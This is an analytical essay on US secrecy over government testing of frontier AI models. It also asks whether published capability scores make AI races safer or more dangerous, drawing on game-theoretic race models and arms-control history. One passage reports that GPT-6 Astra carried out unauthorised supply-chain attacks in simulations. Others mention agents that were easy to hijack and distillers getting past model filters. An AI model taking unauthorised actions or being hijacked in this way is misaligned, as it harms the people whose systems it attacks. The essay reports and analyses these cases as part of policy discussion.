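Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to reveal that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". Competitors learned from this that a review had happened, but they learned nothing about its outcome.

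Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reported that the nonprofit filed the suit in federal court in Washington. The defendants were the Commerce Department, the Treasury Department, and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy.

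A White House spokesperson responded that the government would not necessarily share material widely just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By the autumn, however, the government was relying partly on classification. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it would release none of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

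Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the records and its reasons:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
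| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

A court may still disagree with some of these grounds. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on them by early November.

The lawsuit is about the rules for testing and the companies that get early access. Even if Protect Democracy wins, it will not obtain any model's scores, because it did not ask for them.

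### Was competitive intelligence the reason?

The US government did cite what foreign states could learn when it ended public access to a different set of test reports. In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed its annual reports from its public website. A Defense Department official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

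Critics doubted that explanation because the department had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. But the official did state the concern, and it was plausible, since a foreign government can't buy an American missile defence system and test it. There seems to be no comparable statement about CAISI's reports.

Two official texts raise related concerns. One aim of Executive Order 14409 is to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". A published score does not give anyone the model or describe how to build it, so this aim would not by itself explain the halt. The government also told Protect Democracy that it was withholding the names of trusted partners because it had derived them from AI companies' confidential customer lists. That is a real concern about competitors, but it relates to customers, not test results.

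CAISI's record also counts against the idea that officials were mainly trying to keep information about American capabilities from rivals. The unit had published no report focused on an American developer's model since December 2024, so a halt in June 2026 would have withheld little about American models, mainly their scores as reference models in reports on Chinese ones. When CAISI resumed publishing in July, its assessment of GLM-5.2 still named American models.

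Officials may have been thinking about future reports, though, because CAISI had just extended its access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and might have gone on to report on them. When the Journal's sources cited national security, they may also have partly meant concern about rivals. The evidence more directly supports the contest between agencies as the explanation, because several of the Journal's sources described it and the later reorganisation is consistent with it.

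### The case for secrecy

A government that tests models before their release learns early what attackers and defenders will soon be able to do. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that this head start is the framework's real use, and that a government would want to keep knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private anyway. The argument is convincing for an unreleased model. It is weaker once the model is on sale, because foreign intelligence services can then test it themselves, though only with its safeguards on, while the defenders who would benefit from a warning may lack the staff to do so.

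Secret tests also stay useful for longer. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. An institute can often avoid that problem by publishing a score without the questions, as UK AISI does with its private cyber challenges. This would not work for every classified test. If a benchmark consisted of a few attacks on one type of military network, even naming its subject might reveal too much.

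The strongest argument against publication is that it could reduce governments' access to closed models. Developers submit these models voluntarily, and they might stop if they expected a government to publish embarrassing results. They might also supply only the version they sell to the public and withhold the helpful-only models that make government tests informative.

Experience in Britain suggests this danger is smaller than it sounds. On 28 September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. By 1 December it had tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, without its cyber safeguards and published the results, so OpenAI was evidently still willing to cooperate after an unflattering report. In the United States, OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities.

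OpenAI has its own reasons for this. A respected tester can reassure customers, and a civilian tester may be less likely than the NSA to delay a release. A smaller developer with more to lose from one bad report might behave differently. An institute could reduce the risk by agreeing, before a developer hands over a model, which results it will publish and when.

### The case for publication

Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies fairly. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, says the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The text of the order forbids mandatory licensing, but Transformer reports that the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving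 it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline and to have had little influence on the outcome. A published assessment would have let others judge whether the evidence justified the decision.

A defender of secrecy could reply that Congress can supervise classified work without telling the public, but Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. Congress could ask for both, and a classified annex could hold the details that would help an attacker.

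The benefit to research is easier to preserve under a halt, because CAISI can publish methods without results, and still does, as the uplift draft shows. Its partners can publish too. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI to help agencies judge a model's risks, according to FedScoop. However, researchers use results to find out whether a method works, so a description of a hacking test is much less useful without evidence that it can separate strong models from weak ones.

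Budd's point about unsafe models applies to American products as well as Chinese ones. A hospital choosing between two American models would want to know which is easier to hijack. The developers' own documents help only partly, because each company chooses its tests and the results may not be comparable. But publishing a specific weakness before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and publish later, and an institute can do the same.

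Foreign customers have a further reason to want public results. Hickok predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and that secret, ad hoc decisions will push American allies towards other suppliers. Governments may keep buying American models because they are the best available, but a secret test by an intelligence agency seems unlikely to reassure them.

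Publishing results would not be enough to make readers trust them. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings now that its staff report informally to the White House. Readers who suspect this will discount the results CAISI does publish. If CAISI published its choice of tests before it knew the results, such interference would be easier to detect.

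### Britain kept publishing

UK AISI continued to publish results on named American models after June. Its December report covered both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

UK AISI also withholds much of what it finds. It never published its biology findings from 2024, and its statement on Mythos 5 compared the model with others without giving a score. Britain therefore decides case by case what to publish, so its omissions reveal more than American ones. If UK AISI reports on a model's cyber skills but omits biology, a reader may wonder why, whereas nobody expects CAISI to report on an American model at all.

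British ministers probably find publication easier because an embarrassing report seldom hurts a British company. Nearly all the models are American, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But UK AISI depends on American developers for access to closed models, so it has at least as much reason as CAISI to avoid offending them.

Because Britain still publishes its assessments, the American halt has much less effect on what rival companies and states can learn. The two countries' institutes test many of the same models and have an agreement to share research. A Chinese analyst who wants an official assessment of GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills can read the British one. The United States could keep such results secret only by persuading Britain to withhold them too, or by persuading American developers to stop giving UK AISI access.

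## What do companies and states do with knowledge of a rival's capabilities?

American officials and politicians have cited institute reports mainly to support policies they already favoured. There seems to be no public case of a rival company changing how it trained a model in response to one. According to the US government, Chinese developers train their own models on the answers of American ones, which are a much richer source of information than any report. In theoretical studies, whether rivals become more dangerous when they know more about each other depends largely on how much a small lead is worth.

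### Possible uses and documented ones

A company could use a competitor's scores to decide what to improve, when to release its next model, which model to imitate, or what to put in its advertising. A government could use them to judge whether its country is ahead. Most of the documented cases involve American politicians arguing about who is ahead.

In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's first DeepSeek report to argue against relying on foreign AI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* concluded more broadly that the United States was outperforming China, although CAISI had compared only one Chinese company's models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*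 (2025) quoted a reaction that treated the evaluation as support for an existing opinion, saying it "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in the committees' joint report of 20 November 2026 that NIST had identified a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They concluded that a six-month American lead no longer holds in areas such as cybersecurity. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they recommended banning Chinese models from government systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

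NIST's ranking supports this conclusion only weakly, because the best open-weight model could still be far behind the best closed one. The chairmen also did not say which Zhipu model NIST had ranked. If they meant GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 had already overtaken it on ExploitBench in July. The chairmen's better evidence was an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

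Official estimates of the American lead have varied widely, with little effect on what politicians recommend. In April 2025 the Select Committee put the lead closer to three months than the often-cited 18, and called for stronger export controls, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Five months later Lutnick said DeepSeek was far behind, and he too wanted Americans to avoid Chinese AI. If a politician would recommend much the same policy after either result, the measurement does little to inform that decision, although it may help persuade others.

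| Who cited an institute | Finding | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, 2025 | DeepSeek's models trailed American ones | Warning against foreign AI |
| Senator Ted Budd, June 2026 | DeepSeek's models had security weaknesses | Asking the White House to let CAISI publish |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mythos 5 beat GPT-5.5 on expert cyber tasks | Evidence in its own system card |
| House committees, November 2026 | Zhipu had the most cyber-capable open-weight model | Arguing for restrictions on Chinese models |

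Anthropic's system card is the closest of these to marketing, because it includes a government institute's favourable comparison with a competitor's product. However, a system card is mainly a safety document, and Anthropic did not need the comparison to learn about OpenAI. Moonshot AI could have made similar use of CAISI's statement that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it is unclear whether the company did.

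Two Chinese-language articles from 2026 discuss the gap between American and Chinese models without mentioning CAISI. In April, China Review News Agency's *美報告：中國已幾乎抹平美國人工智能優勢* used Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. If Arena's scale works like the Elo scale described earlier, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In August, the news site Guancha interviewed Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, for *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* The article accepted that Chinese models still trailed the most advanced American ones, but its introduction cited no institute's score.

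Chinese officials pay attention to the cyber capabilities of American AI models. According to The Korea Times, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a September article that AI could make it easier to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and named Claude and GPT as examples. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced these capabilities themselves, so he need not have learned of them from British reports.

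None of these cases shows a report changing a rival's technical decision. Companies seldom explain why they train a model on more programming tasks or bring forward a launch, so a report may have influenced such a decision without anyone disclosing it. A developer would probably want to confirm a competitor's score with its own tests before moving engineers or computing power, and those tests would then influence the decision more than the report did.

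### Copying the model instead of reading its scores

To distil a model, known as the teacher, a developer sends it many questions and tasks and keeps the good answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, to make the student more likely to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the teacher's weights or training data. To distil a closed model, it usually needs only paid access and a way around the seller's restrictions.

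On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting tokens from US AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

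The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They wrote that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and that American companies were also helping supply training data.

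Beijing rejected the accusations as unfounded and pointed out that many AI companies use distillation. The three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Their complaint is about unauthorised access and restricted capabilities. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested. Some are also tentative; in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot "may have" operated a covert distillation platform, according to a statement from the House Homeland Security Committee.

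Even if the agencies have overstated how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, it transfers far more information than a capability profile does. CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4 Pro contains at most 36 scores, from nine tests of four models. A score rounded to the nearest percent carries less than seven bits of information, so the whole table fits into about 30 bytes. A billion tokens of English text is about four gigabytes, more than 100 million times as much.

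Even a small amount of information can be valuable if it tells a company where to look. But a test score also differs from a model's outputs in content, not just in volume. A student model can learn from a teacher's solution to a programming task, but not from the fact that the teacher solved 78% of such tasks.

### Would a profile help an imitator?

A capability profile might help an imitator choose which model to copy. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 was much larger on CAISI's private PortBench than on the public software test, so an imitator that wanted to improve its model's programming might have sent more of its questions to GPT-5.5. But it was already sending questions to both models, so it could also have tried them on the tasks it cared about at little extra cost. An imitator can also copy several models at once, so it doesn't have to choose.

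A report on a model tested without its safeguards offers newer information, but an imitator will find it harder to use. UK AISI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could take over a well-defended network when its cyber safeguards were off. The public version's filters should block a customer who asks for help with the same attack. An imitator therefore learns that the skill exists but can't get the examples needed to copy it, unless it finds a way past the filters.

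After distilling a rival's model, a company could use held-out tests to check whether the copying worked. Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A student model may have learned to imitate its teacher's answers to familiar questions without acquiring the teacher's wider ability. A large drop in scores from public to held-out tests, like V4 Pro's, would be consistent with this. But a model trained on material close to the public tests would show the same drop, so the scores don't establish that DeepSeek distilled anything.

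The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out in late 2024, about when the agencies say the distillation began. But both models were already famous and on sale, so the timing is no reason to think that the reports started the campaigns.

### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Knowledge of a rival could also affect how much risk a developer takes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed this with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They assume the following:

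- Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score in the race is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

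Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that every team chooses the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra risk ε of disaster, so it also loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

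Now suppose two teams know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so the laggard has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1, and the race ends in disaster 90% of the time.

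In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Two teams with e = 1 each choose a safety level equal to half their own capability, up to a maximum safety level of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
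|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The middle rows show why Armstrong and colleagues warn about "the curse of too much information". When skill matters a lot, two teams are seldom both weak, but two strong teams can easily be close in capability and will cut corners if they know it. Armstrong and colleagues also point out the exception in the last row, where enmity is lower and μ is small. There, the race is safer when both teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

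Two AI developers that each know only their own capability could in principle learn each other's from a government report. But a published score measures a finished model, which in this theory corresponds to capability minus safety. A rival can't tell from a high score whether the developer is highly skilled or has neglected safety. A report that also covers safeguards, as the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, gives the rival somewhat better evidence.

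### What happens if luck matters?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, a state with performance k₁ beats a state with performance k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. They call m the decisiveness of the race. If m is small, luck matters a lot. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and their model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

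If two states have equal performance, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one then cuts its safety by 0.1 to gain 0.1 in performance, its chance of winning rises to 52% when m is 1, 62% when m is 5, and 88% when m is 20. The cut also adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster if that state wins, whatever the value of m. This is a poor trade when m is 1 but may be tempting when m is 20.

Public knowledge therefore leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part in the race, and the second when the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, sharing both states' capabilities made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

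It is hard to say which side of that line AI is on. By Epoch AI's measure, the lead has recently changed hands about every seven weeks, which suggests that a small lead has not yet been decisive. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to become more decisive as a technology matures and developers understand better what their effort will achieve. A small lead could also become much more decisive if it let one company automate its own research. Publishing capabilities could then go from making the race safer to making it more dangerous.

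### Can a credible report calm a race?

A report could calm a race if one side has been overestimating the other. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein wrote that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". The United States later overestimated the Soviet Union's stock of long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when American officials learned of their mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

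Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing its capabilities. That may have been possible in 1957, but the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, that the Manhattan Project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. Correct information may come too late to stop a programme that already has money, staff and political support.

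An accurate report can also alarm its readers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the American government immediately gave its own delayed satellite project a higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases are a weak test of it.

In theory, an accurate report can make a leading developer either more or less cautious, depending on the size of the lead it reports. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with two teams and e = 1, a leader with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. It raises that level to 0.8 if it learns that it leads by 0.8, and cuts it to 0.2 if it learns that it leads by 0.2.

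High hostility may reverse the effect of a large gap between rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later study of technology races, found that a laggard will not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A very hostile state that learns it is far behind may believe it can win only by moving fast and neglecting safety.

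There is little sign that CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind reassured Washington, since the House committees were calling for new restrictions six months later. Some people in China also see a gap as no reason to stop competing. Cai told Guancha that more American pressure would turn China's effort to catch up with closed American models into a competition over open ones. These reactions don't rule out credible reports having a calming effect, but that probably also requires some agreement about what each side will refrain from doing.

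### Openness can help a rival attack

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state under an arms control agreement must be open enough to prove it is complying, but not so open that it exposes itself to attack. For example, inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal.

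Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. In a simplified version without discounting of future payoffs, a state will comply only if

S[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

Suppose a state has agreed not to arm but could try to do so secretly. With invented values, the deal gives the state a benefit of 10, which it would lose if caught. Becoming armed would gain it 50, trying has a cost of 1, and the chance of success in a given period is 10%. For the deal to hold, the other side must be able to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If spies can detect only a fifth, the deal needs inspections, and inspections may reveal targets.

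Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

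A published capability score creates much less danger than an inspection does. An attacker can't use a score of 71% on a hacking test to locate a data centre, steal the model's weights or copy its training methods. Security findings are riskier to publish. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were easy to hijack, and a foreign intelligence service could use that knowledge against organisations that had installed them. A government therefore has a reason to publish weaknesses in foreign models more readily than weaknesses in the models its own agencies use.

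The same lack of detail makes a test score poor evidence that a state is keeping an agreement. A government could submit a moderately capable model for testing and keep a stronger one secret. If an agreement limited the computing power used in training, a score could not show whether the developer had stayed within the limit. Inspectors would need to see data centres or training records, which would bring back the full conflict between openness and security.

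Scores might help more in negotiating an agreement than in enforcing one. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is of certain sizes. Negotiators would therefore need an estimate of the gap that both sides believed. They could get one more easily from joint tests than from one government's report on the other's companies.

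Coe and Vaynman explain that the most successful arms agreement between the world wars covered only large warships, because each side could verify those limits by espionage, without inspections. Similarly, the United States and China can already test most of each other's released models without permission, so an agreement covering only those models would be fairly easy to monitor. But a state could get around it by keeping its best model unreleased.
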